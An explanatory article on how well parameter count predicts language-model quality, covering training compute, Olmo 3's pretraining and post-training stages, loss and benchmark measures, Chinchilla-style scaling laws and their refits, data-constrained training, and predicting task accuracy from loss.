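# Model size as a predictor of language model quality, and the division of effort between pretraining and fine-tuning

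## What size, quality, pretraining and fine-tuning mean

A language model is a neural network that predicts which words are likely to come next in a text. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants write their answers this way, one word or part of a word at a time. People often judge a model by its size, which usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In pretraining, which comes first, the model learns to predict a very large body of text. Post-training covers everything after that and turns the model into one that answers questions and follows instructions. Both cost money, so a developer has to decide how much to spend on a bigger or longer pretraining run and how much on post-training, which often relies on answers written by stronger models.

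Researchers disagree about how well a model's size predicts the quality of its outputs, and about how much fine-tuning adds. They disagree partly because "size" has two meanings for many current models and "quality" has at least four.

### Parameters, tokens and compute

A model reads text as tokens, each one a word or a piece of a word. In the simplest design every parameter takes part in the arithmetic on every token, which makes the cost of training easy to estimate. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, counted 2 operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce a prediction at each token. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter ought to change, costs about twice that, so 4 more. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the training compute C is therefore

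$$C \approx 6ND$$

in floating-point operations, or FLOP. The formula leaves out a cost that grows with the length of text in view, which is small for wide networks reading short passages.

Take Olmo 3, a family of models that the Allen Institute for AI built in two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, put the main pretraining run of the larger model at 5.5 trillion tokens. That gives

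$$6 \times (32 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.5 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.06 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP.}$$

European regulators appear to use the same formula. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports an example from the European Commission's guidelines with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion tokens and 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which matches the formula's result. Size and compute are still different measures. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, which took about 2.5 × 10²³ FLOP. A 32-billion-parameter model would have used the same amount of compute after 1.3 trillion tokens.

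Many recent models use only some of their parameters for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, much of the network consists of parallel blocks called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The model's total parameter count includes everything it stores, while its smaller active count includes only the parameters used for any one token. Mixtral, the example in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), has 47 billion total and 13 billion active parameters, so it needs the memory of a 47-billion-parameter model but does the arithmetic of a 13-billion-parameter one. Training compute also depends on the active count, so *LLaDA MoE v2* (2026) uses activated computation in its scaling analysis.

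Even the active count depends on whether it includes the table in which the model looks up each incoming token. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model with 31,749,975,232 parameters in total, whose router picks 6 of 128 experts in each expert layer. Its active count is 3.31 billion without the table and 3.75 billion with it. By the 6ND estimate, this model takes about a tenth as much compute per training token as the larger Olmo 3 model, which also has about 32 billion parameters but uses all of them for every token.

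### One model through its stages

Ettinger and colleagues released the data, code and intermediate versions of Olmo 3 along with the final models, so an outsider can follow the 32-billion-parameter model's development from start to finish.

Pretraining used web pages, academic papers, computer code and similar text. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Two shorter stages then used the same method. "Midtraining" used 100 billion tokens richer in maths, code and question-answering (the team ran it twice and averaged the two resulting models), and a last stage of 100 billion tokens mixed in long documents. The result is the base model. In principle a base model only continues text, so it may respond to a question with an answer or with more questions. In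 practice the distinction between base and fine-tuned models is less clear, because the team deliberately included instructions and worked reasoning in the midtraining data. Midtraining raised the model's average on a set of maths tests from 48.4 to 69.7 with no increase in parameters.

Fine-tuning came next. This is further training on chosen examples of inputs and good outputs. The model still learns to predict the next token, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes for the previous Olmo generation, but it now trains on pairs of prompts and responses. Olmo 3 had about 2.25 million of these pairs. Two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, produced most of the reasoning and answers, so this is imitation data, meaning outputs from a stronger model (the teacher) that a student model learns from. Training on a teacher's outputs, or on the probabilities it gives to each token, is also called distillation.

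Imitation eventually stopped improving Olmo 3. Its performance fell when the team fine-tuned it further on reasoning from Qwen 3 32B, another strong model. Qwen's answers were more useful when contrasted with worse ones. For 200,000 prompts, the team paired an answer from Qwen 3 32B with a worse one from a model of 0.6 billion parameters, and trained Olmo 3 to favour the better answer. This method, direct preference optimisation, is still a form of fine-tuning, since Olmo 3 wrote none of the text.

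In reinforcement learning, the model trains on text it generates itself. Olmo 3 made several attempts at each of roughly 100,000 prompts, and a program scored them, for instance by checking a mathematical answer or running code against tests. For open-ended chat, another language model did the scoring. Training then weights each attempt by how far its score is above or below the average for that prompt. If 2 of 8 attempts are right, the average is 0.25, so the right ones get +0.75 and become more likely, while the wrong ones get −0.25 and become less likely. If all 8 succeed or all 8 fail, the training procedure drops the group because no attempt scores above or below the average.

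The base stages took about 47 days on up to 1,024 GPUs, and this first round of post-training took about nine days. The team later continued the reinforcement learning for another 21 days on 224 GPUs and released the result as Olmo 3.1 Think. The same base also led to a second line of models, Olmo 3 Instruct, which answer without long reasoning. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) describes how the two lines branched. All of these models have 32 billion parameters, so they can't be distinguished by parameter count.

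### Pretraining loss

The standard score for a base model is its pretraining loss: the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true next token, on held-out text, meaning text it did not train on. For T predicted tokens,

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(\text{token}_t \mid \text{all earlier tokens}).$$

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains loss with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose each word is one token and the model gives "really" a probability of 0.05 after "I", "like" 0.25 after "I really", and "chocolate" 0.02 after "I really like" (the numbers are invented). The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 3.00, 1.39 and 3.91, and the loss is their average, 2.76. A better model might give "chocolate" 0.10, which would lower the loss to 2.23. Perplexity is e to the power of the loss, or 15.9 for the weaker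 model and 9.3 for the better one, which is why the loss is also called log-perplexity.

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure for comparing developers' models. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the idea but pointed out that the score covers only pretraining and changes with the training data and the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. The chocolate sentence illustrates the tokenizer problem. If another tokenizer cuts "chocolate" in two, the weaker model might give the first half a probability of 0.02 and the second half, by then nearly certain, 0.99. The model predicts the sentence no better than before, but its average falls from 2.76 to 2.08 because it is now taken over four tokens. Dividing by the length of the text in bytes mostly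 corrects this, giving about 0.54 bits per byte with either tokenizer. Ettinger and colleagues used bits per byte for their small-scale tests.

### Four meanings of quality

"Quality" can mean how well a model predicts text. It can also mean benchmark accuracy, the share of a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model gets right. A third meaning is human preference, which is measured by having people choose between two answers to the same request, without an answer key. A model can do well on all three measures and still confidently state falsehoods or help with a dangerous request, so truthfulness and safety need separate tests.

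These measures can change separately while size stays fixed. The table shows Olmo 3 Think 32B's scores through post-training, as reported by Ettinger and colleagues. MATH is a set of competition problems, IFBench tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and PopQA tests recall of facts about lesser-known subjects. AlpacaEval uses a language model as the judge to approximate human preference. The table omits loss because it describes the base model.

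| Test | After fine-tuning on imitation data | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning | After longer reinforcement learning (Olmo 3.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 95.6 | 95.9 | 96.1 | 96.2 |
| IFBench | 37.0 | 34.4 | 47.6 | 68.1 |
| PopQA | 33.1 | 37.0 | 31.9 | 30.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |
| Safety | 64.8 | 65.3 | 68.8 | 83.6 |

The longer reinforcement learning clearly made the model better at safety and following instructions. But its score fell by 5 points on AlpacaEval, which uses an AI judge, and its MATH score had almost no room left to improve. Scores vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of about 1.2 points on AlpacaEval and 0.25 on MATH, but the AlpacaEval drop is too large to be explained by this variation.

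### One score from many benchmarks

Most comparisons use "quality" to mean benchmark accuracy. But developers test their models on different benchmarks, and a benchmark stops being informative once every new model gets nearly everything right. A capability index addresses this by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The best-known index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. It is based on a method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) applied to around 40 benchmarks and 200 models in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*.

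The method borrows from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model m a capability C_m (no relation to compute), and each benchmark b a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b (C_m - D_b)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The benchmark's slope sets how sharply scores change around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. Raising a model's capability from 140 to 150 raises its predicted score from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

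Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together to fit the known scores. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be placed on one scale, because other models have scores on benchmarks from both sets. Only the difference between capability and difficulty enters the formula, so the zero point and units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixes them by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It includes a model only if the model has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, and it gives a 90% interval for each estimate.

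The index shares the faults of the benchmarks it combines. Epoch AI warns that developers can tune a model to particular benchmarks, that there is some evidence that makers of open-weight models (those with downloadable parameters) do so more aggressively, and that a specialised model may score low despite being very good in its field. The index excludes leaderboards built on users' votes because its method needs scores between 0 and 1, so it captures little about human preference. A more basic objection is that some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models, which is difficult to reconcile with a single scale of difficulty. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the one ability with four, and Ho and colleagues themselves call the single number over-simplified.

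The index is useful for questions about size, though, because it is calculated only from benchmark scores. Comparing it with parameters, compute, release dates or loss is therefore not circular. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared open-weight reasoning models whose base models had equal perplexity, and estimated that their index scores still rose over time, about half as fast as those of the best open-weight models. So benchmark accuracy can improve without better prediction of text.

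### Same recipe, different recipe

Size became the usual shorthand for quality because larger models seemed to be better and a parameter count is easy to publicize. OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters in 2019, and GPT-3, released a year later, had 175 billion and was plainly better. Experiments by Kaplan and colleagues also supported the shorthand. Loss fell smoothly as models grew, while the shape of the network hardly mattered. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of a 48-layer model of similar size. They found that data and compute mattered as well as parameters.

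The leading US developers now rarely publish that count. Training compute figures are also much scarcer for closed models, especially recent ones, according to a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. In November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining loss, a disclosure Raschka called "rare transparency".

Where sizes are public, how well they predict quality depends on what else differs between the models. Everything other than size, here called the recipe, includes the training text, the design of the network and the post-training. The 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3 Think have nearly the same recipe. Ettinger and colleagues ran both through 17 tests, and the larger model scored higher on all but the safety test. It scored 72.5 against 64.6 on a hard mathematics contest and 85.4 against 77.8 on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge. Judged by this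 pair alone, size is an excellent predictor of accuracy, although the larger model also had about four times the pretraining compute.

When models are trained with different recipes, a larger model can score much lower on math than a smaller one. Apertus Instruct, with 70 billion parameters, scores 36.2 on MATH, while the small Olmo 3 Think, at a tenth of that size, scores 95.1. Scores also differ widely at the same size. The institute's previous 32-billion-parameter model, OLMo 2 Instruct, scores 49.2, while Olmo 3.1 Think scores 96.2. Much of this gap probably comes from training the Olmo 3 Think models to reason at length before they answer, which is part of the recipe. The order is quite different on PopQA, which requires a model to have stored the facts. OLMo 2 scores 37.2, Apertus 33.6, Olmo 3.1 30.9 and the small Olmo 3 23.7.

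So size may predict quality well among models built by one recipe but poorly among models built by different ones. Researchers who train their own models can keep the recipe fixed and change only the size, but released models also differ in whatever else each developer changed, and researchers comparing them often don't know what that was.

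## Controlled training runs: how loss falls with parameters and data

To isolate the effect of size, researchers train dozens or hundreds of models with the same recipe, varying only the number of parameters and training tokens. They fit a curve, called a scaling law, to the models' pretraining losses and extend it to models much larger than any they have trained. This saves money, because a developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once and has to choose the size beforehand.

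With a fixed amount of training compute, doubling the parameters N means halving the tokens D. The compute-optimal model uses the split between the two that gives the lowest loss.

### Kaplan against Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues trained models of up to 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens of web text. Where text was plentiful, doubling the parameters cut the loss by about 5%. They found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.73. A developer following this rule with a thousand times more compute would use 155 times the parameters but only 6.5 times the tokens, and would stop training well before the loss levelled off.

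Developers trained very large models on similar amounts of text. GPT-3 and DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher were each trained on 300 billion tokens, and the 530-billion-parameter Megatron-Turing NLG on 270 billion.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that models like these were much too large for the compute used to train them. They trained more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens. In one part of the study, they fixed nine compute budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. At each budget, loss fell and then rose as model size increased. The smallest models lacked the capacity to learn everything in the text, and the largest used up the budget after too little text. The team fitted a parabola to each budget's results to estimate the size with the lowest loss,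 then tracked how that size changed as compute grew.

The best model size for a given amount of compute grew as compute to the power 0.49. Two other analyses of the runs gave exponents of 0.50 and 0.46. Parameters and training tokens should therefore grow about equally, each by roughly 32 times when compute grows 1,000 times. At the scales of interest, this works out to around 20 tokens per parameter.

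Hoffmann and colleagues traced the disagreement partly to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers lower it during a run. Partway through a long run, the learning rate is still high, so the loss is worse than it would be at the end of a shorter run with its own schedule. Kaplan and colleagues used one schedule, about 130 billion tokens long, and treated the loss partway through as the result of shorter training. This made short training look worse than it is. At small compute budgets, the error favoured small models trained for a long time, but it faded as budgets grew, so the best model size seemed to increase faster with budget than it does.

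The range of model sizes also mattered. Most of the models in the later study had over 500 million parameters, while many of Kaplan's had under 100 million, and the best size for a given amount of compute doesn't follow quite the same trend for small models as for large ones.

The teams also counted parameters differently. Kaplan and colleagues left out the token lookup table, which is a large part of a small model. In the models Chai and Xiong trained for *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026), the table made up 53% of the smallest and 15% of the largest. The largest is 16 times the size of the smallest without the table and 9 times with it, so leaving it out makes size appear to grow faster.

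Researchers still debate how much each of these differences contributed, and some suspect that the training text played a part. But Hoffmann and colleagues tested the two rules directly at a budget of 10²¹ FLOP, for which Kaplan's rule gives a model of about 4.7 billion parameters and theirs gives about 2.8 billion. They trained both models, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

### The loss formula

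One of the three analyses fitted a single formula to all the runs:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and text, because the next word can't always be predicted with certainty. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training text.

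Gopher is a good example. Hoffmann and colleagues used its compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the tokens. The formula gives these predictions:

| | Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Parameter term | 0.052 | 0.083 |
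| Data term | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

Chinchilla's smaller size raises its predicted loss by 0.031 relative to Gopher's, while its larger training set lowers it by 0.088. Chinchilla also used somewhat more compute by the 6ND estimate, 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP against Gopher's 5.0 × 10²³, but this doesn't account for its lower predicted loss. Cutting its training to 1.2 trillion tokens would equalize the compute, and its predicted loss would still round to 1.94.

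The formula also gives the value of small changes. Giving Gopher 1% more tokens would lower its loss by 0.0007, while 1% more parameters would lower it by 0.0002, at the same extra cost. A developer should keep moving compute from parameters to tokens until the two gains are equal. Solving for that point gives

$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\,\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\,\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)},$$

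so the two grow at the same rate when α and β are equal.

Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a varied collection of documents, and answered 67.6% of MMLU questions correctly against Gopher's 60.0%. This was a demanding test, because Gopher's compute budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the study's nine fixed budgets. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that it was the only comparison at that scale. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser (the procedure that updates the parameters) than Gopher, a slightly different tokenizer and a different mix of text, and some of its advantage probably came from those changes.

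### Diminishing returns

The exponents are well below 1, so each further reduction in loss costs much more than the last. Halving the parameter term takes

$$2^{1/0.34} \approx 7.7$$

times as many parameters. Halving the data term takes about 12 times as many tokens. If a developer increases both in the best proportion, halving all of the loss above the floor takes roughly 90 times the compute.

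With the training text held constant, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters lowers the predicted loss by 0.19. Going from 10 billion to 100 billion lowers it by another 0.09, and from 100 billion to 1 trillion by another 0.04. Gopher would have needed about 2.15 trillion parameters to lower its predicted loss by 0.026. Even an infinitely large model trained on Gopher's 300 billion tokens would have a predicted loss only 0.052 lower than Gopher's, or about 1.94, the same as Chinchilla's.

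This helps explain why parameter count can be a poor guide to loss among large models. When the parameter term is already small, differences in size change the loss only slightly, and a difference in the amount of training text can easily outweigh that effect.

### The refit

The published constants turned out to be slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered it from a chart in the paper, reading each model's size and compute from the position of a dot and its loss from the dot's colour. They fitted the same formula to 240 of these runs and got

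$$L(N,D) = 1.817 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}.$$

Part of the difference came from rounding β, which the original fit put at 0.2849 and the paper printed as 0.28. Because D is so large, this rounding inflates the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The other cause was a fault in the fitting program, which stopped before it had found the best values, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed. Stopping early also explains why the paper reported such narrow margins of error. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that margins that narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs.

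The refit removes a contradiction in the original paper. The formula had implied about 70 tokens per parameter, while the other two analyses gave about 20, the ratio the team used to train Chinchilla. With the new constants, the formula also gives about 20. It now predicts that adding 1% to Chinchilla's parameters would lower the loss by almost exactly as much as adding 1% to its tokens, as it should at the optimum.

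With the refit, the predicted losses in the worked example become 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla. The smaller model still has the lower loss, but by less than half the previous margin. Returns also diminish less steeply, and halving the loss above the floor now takes about 50 times the compute. The refit also makes the uncertainty clearer. For a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter is consistent with the data, which would mean a model of anywhere from about 2 trillion parameters down to about 650 billion.

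### Constants for one recipe

Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on a different web dataset and on computer code, and the best model size grew with compute at nearly the same rate. This suggested that the rule might hold for most text, but more recent work makes that doubtful.

Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, prepared 23 versions of the same kind of web text. For some they removed duplicates, offensive pages or garbled text, and for others they had a language model rewrite the pages as textbook chapters or questions and answers. They trained more than 2,000 models of 100 million to 8 billion parameters and fitted the loss formula separately for each version. All five constants, including the exponents, differed between versions. A version that gave the lowest loss in small runs could be overtaken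 by another in larger ones, so a developer who picks a dataset from small experiments may pick the wrong one for a large model.

The best split between parameters and tokens changed too. At the compute of Llama 3.1, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, the best number of parameters differed between versions by a factor of up to 14, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters by a factor of up to 182. These are long extrapolations, and the second figure needs caution, because a run with the largest model and the most tokens in the study would have used about a four-thousandth of Llama 3.1's compute. The fitted floor also ranged from 0.05 to 0.50 across five filtered versions of the web text, although in theory it mostly reflects how unpredictable language is. The curves evidently fit the small runs but don't determine each constant very precisely.

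The finding that cleaner text can substitute for model size is easier to believe, though exactly how much it can substitute is uncertain for the same reason. Removing exact duplicates cut the dataset to 83% of its original size, and the fitted curves imply that a developer could then reach the same loss with about a hundredth of the compute.

Language can also make a difference. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian models, used the same method, fitting valleys at twenty fixed compute budgets. It found that the best model size grew as compute to the power 0.423, but warns against treating this as a law for Romanian. The table shows what each study's exponent would mean for a developer with ten times more compute.

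| Study | Exponent for the best size | Parameters multiply by | Tokens multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 0.73 | 5.4 | 1.9 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, fixed budgets | 0.49 | 3.1 | 3.2 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, refit | 0.51 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| *Neurograf v1* | 0.42 | 2.6 | 3.8 |
| Ardalani and colleagues, five filtered web datasets | 0.30 to 0.48 | 2.0 to 3.0 | 3.3 to 5.0 |

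All the studies after Kaplan's found that tokens should grow about as fast as parameters or faster, but their constants differ too much for a developer to rely on published values instead of running its own experiments.

Even with one training recipe, a loss formula can fit well and still predict poorly outside the range it was fitted to. *Skaling* (2026), which proposes a different formula, reports that the Chinchilla formula explained 99.5% of the variation in one large set of runs. But its error on runs far outside the fitted range was about three times its error inside the range, and about six times on another set of runs.

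### When the text runs out

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every training token is new. But developers are running short of good text, and compute is growing much faster than the supply. A model can train on the same text several times, and each complete pass is called an epoch. Repetition works well at first. Chai and Xiong found that a token in the second epoch was worth between 0.87 and 1.02 times as much as a new one. Tokens in later epochs are worth less, and eventually the model overfits, memorising its training text and getting worse at predicting other text.

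An earlier study, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, fitted a law for repeated text to more than 400 models, some trained for as many as 1,500 epochs. It discounted repeated tokens until further repeats added nothing, so it could not describe a loss that rises. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, instead added a penalty to the Chinchilla formula. In its simplest form the penalty is

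$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U},$$

where R is the number of extra epochs, U is the number of unique tokens and P is a fitted constant. Doubling the size of the model doubles the cost of each repeat. Chai and Xiong measured this cost directly and found that it depended on nearly the same quantity, raised to the power 1.07.

Lovelace and colleagues found that when text is scarce, a larger model trained for fewer epochs can be better than a smaller one trained for more epochs with the same compute. They tested this with 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. The Chinchilla formula, which counts repeated tokens as new, led to a model of 700 million parameters trained for 10 epochs. Their own formula led to a model of 2.2 billion parameters trained for 3 epochs. The larger model had a lower perplexity, 17.73 compared with 20.44.

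Whether there is a limit to useful model size seems to depend on the training recipe. Chai and Xiong used one recipe throughout and found a limit. For 500 million unique tokens, their fitted formula puts the lowest loss at 164 million parameters and 5.3 epochs. Within the range they tested, extra compute beyond that point raises the loss, however a developer divides it between parameters and epochs. Lovelace and colleagues trained a much larger model on the same amount of unique text with a different recipe, and it still did better than their smaller ones.

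In *Pre-training under Infinite Compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues trained models of different sizes on only 200 million tokens of text. With standard settings, a model of 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one of 600 million. They then retuned the settings for each size, chiefly by raising the weight decay, which pulls every parameter towards zero during training and so discourages memorising. The largest models needed about 30 times the usual weight decay. After retuning, the loss fell steadily with size, up to a model with 140 times as many parameters as the 20-to-1 rule would allow for that much text.

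Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, fitted rules for how weight decay and learning rate should change with model size, the amount of text and the number of epochs, then fitted a loss formula to models trained by those rules. With the amount of text held constant, the best model size kept growing with compute. For 5 trillion tokens, the Chinchilla rule gives 250 billion parameters whatever the compute budget, while their formula gives about 7,000 times as many at 10²⁹ FLOP.

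That figure is a very long extrapolation. Vegesna and colleagues checked their training settings at 16 times the compute used in their fit, while 10²⁹ FLOP is about 100,000 times the pretraining compute of the larger Olmo 3. The parameter count is also the total for an ensemble, a group of models whose predictions are averaged, so no single network would be that large.

The best model size can also keep growing after extra parameters have nearly stopped lowering the loss. On the curve Kim and colleagues fitted, their 1.4-billion-parameter model was within about 0.04 of the loss that an infinitely large one would reach. Averaging three separately trained 300-million-parameter models gave a lower loss than that limit. A single 300-million-parameter model, trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight, kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement. Extra parameters may therefore help during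 training without being needed in the finished model.

### Small models trained for longer

Compute-optimal training minimises loss for a given training budget but doesn't account for the compute needed to run the model afterwards. A popular model processes a huge number of tokens for its users, and each token takes about 2 operations per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that developers train small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter to reduce the compute needed to run them.

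The refitted formula predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla. It predicts that a model half the size, with 35 billion parameters, would reach the same loss after about 3.65 trillion tokens, or 104 per parameter. Training the smaller model would take 7.7 × 10²³ FLOP, 30% more than Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³. It would then use half as much compute per token to run, which would make up for the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens.

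A developer can shrink the model only so far. At 20 billion parameters, matching Chinchilla's loss would take about 16 trillion tokens and more than three times its training compute. Below about 11 billion parameters, no amount of text would be enough, because the parameter term alone would exceed Chinchilla's total loss above the floor. Very long pretraining can also make a model harder to fine-tune.

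In practice, developers train on well over 20 tokens per parameter. Llama 3.1 used about 39, and Olmo 3 used about 170 at 32 billion parameters and more than 800 at 7 billion. According to Kim and colleagues, models meant to be cheap to run are now trained on up to 2,000.

Generating many answers to one question multiplies the compute needed to run a model, which strengthens the case for small models. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) put training and repeated sampling into a single budget and chose the model size, the number of training tokens and the number of samples together. Under this combined budget, training a smaller model for longer is compute-optimal.

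Parameter count is a weaker sign of quality because a small model may come from a developer with little compute or from one that used a lot of compute to make the model cheap to run. Readers can use the loss formula to tell these cases apart only if the developer publishes both the model's size and the number of training tokens.

### Loss and usefulness

All of these formulas predict loss, but researchers can't tell from loss alone what a model can do. The predicted gap in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla was between 0.03 and 0.06, depending on the constants. Chinchilla scored nearly 8 points higher on MMLU, improving on 51 of the exam's 57 subjects and getting worse on four, including college mathematics and formal logic. The formulas can't predict these changes, so researchers need separate experiments to relate loss to test scores.

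Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher at predicting text, but it was no less likely to produce offensive text. Hoffmann and colleagues generated 25,000 passages from Chinchilla without a prompt and scored them for toxicity with an automatic classifier. The average score was 0.087, compared with 0.081 for Gopher.

The formulas also apply only to base models. They predict the same loss for the 35- and 70-billion-parameter models in the example above, but they can't predict whether the two models would answer the same factual questions correctly, or whether they would be equally good assistants after the same fine-tuning.

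## Task tests on model families: when lower loss means better answers

Scaling laws predict a model's loss, but developers also want to know how well the model will do at particular tasks. Researchers usually predict this in two steps. First, they train small models from one family, which share a design and training text, and use their losses to predict the loss of a larger model in that family. Then they test the small models on the task, plot their scores against their losses, and extend the curve to the larger model's predicted loss.

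The method works only if loss is a good summary of what a model has learned, which is often true within one family. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that models with equal pretraining loss got similar scores regardless of size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes later evidence that this holds even when researchers change the network's design or the tokenizer, as long as the training text stays the same. So a 35-billion-parameter model trained for longer should do about as well on most tasks as a 70-billion-parameter model with the same loss. However, *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) cites experiments in which models with nearly identical losses differed substantially in task performance.

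The curve from loss to score is also hard to extend. On a test with four options per question, a weak model scores about 25% by guessing. Accuracy then climbs as loss falls, and eventually levels off. Researchers often fit an S-shaped curve to this, for example

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.25 + \frac{0.70}{1+e^{10(L-2.0)}},$$

where L is the loss and the constants are invented. Here a fall in loss from 2.3 to 2.2 raises accuracy from 28% to 33%, while a fall from 2.1 to 2.0 raises it from 44% to 60%. If all of a researcher's small models have losses above 2.2, their scores give little indication of where the steep part begins.

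*Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) compared this two-step method with simpler formulas that predict accuracy directly from compute. It fitted both to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and used them to predict the accuracy of larger models. The two-step method often fitted the small models better but predicted the larger ones worse. This may be partly because it assumes that one average loss is enough to predict every task, an assumption that *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises. A model's average loss might fall because it has become better at predicting computer code, which may do little for its answers about history.

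### Why the wrong options matter

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) investigated another problem with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* The loss on the right answer isn't always enough to predict whether a model will choose it. Suppose a model gives the right option a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it gives each of the three wrong options 0.2, but incorrectly if it gives one of them 0.5 and the other two 0.05 each. The loss on the right answer is 0.92 in both cases.

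The team tested five model families on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks. For each question, they measured how closely a family's scores rose with training compute. On ARC Challenge, a science exam, the correlation between compute and the log probability of the right answer was above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they divided the right answer's probability by the total probability of the available options, only 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the correlation further.

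A larger model usually gives more probability to the right option, but it often gives more to the wrong ones too, presumably because it has learned what a plausible answer looks like. Even when two questions have the same probability on the right option, the probability on the wrong ones can differ by orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't remove the problem, because a small shift towards one wrong option can change an answer while a large shift towards another has no effect. To predict accuracy properly, a researcher would have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. Schaeffer and colleagues thought this might be possible but didn't show that it was.

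### How often the predictions work

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) tested how often task scores follow a predictable curve as loss changes. They plotted scores against loss for 46 tasks from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, who had trained models on several bodies of text. They counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. Only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) met this criterion.

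The other 28 failed in several ways. On some tasks, scores fell as loss improved, or rose and then fell. On others, the scores were very noisy or had no visible trend. Scores on still others, called "breakthrough" tasks, stayed flat for a long time and then climbed steeply.

The text used to measure loss also affected how the models compared. Losses of models trained on different text are comparable only when measured on the same held-out text. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on two web collections, C4 and RedPajama, followed the same curve on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings. When they measured it on computer code, C4 seemed much better. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, RedPajama seemed better by one measure and C4 by the other. These differences came only from the change in measured loss, since the models and their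 answers stayed the same.

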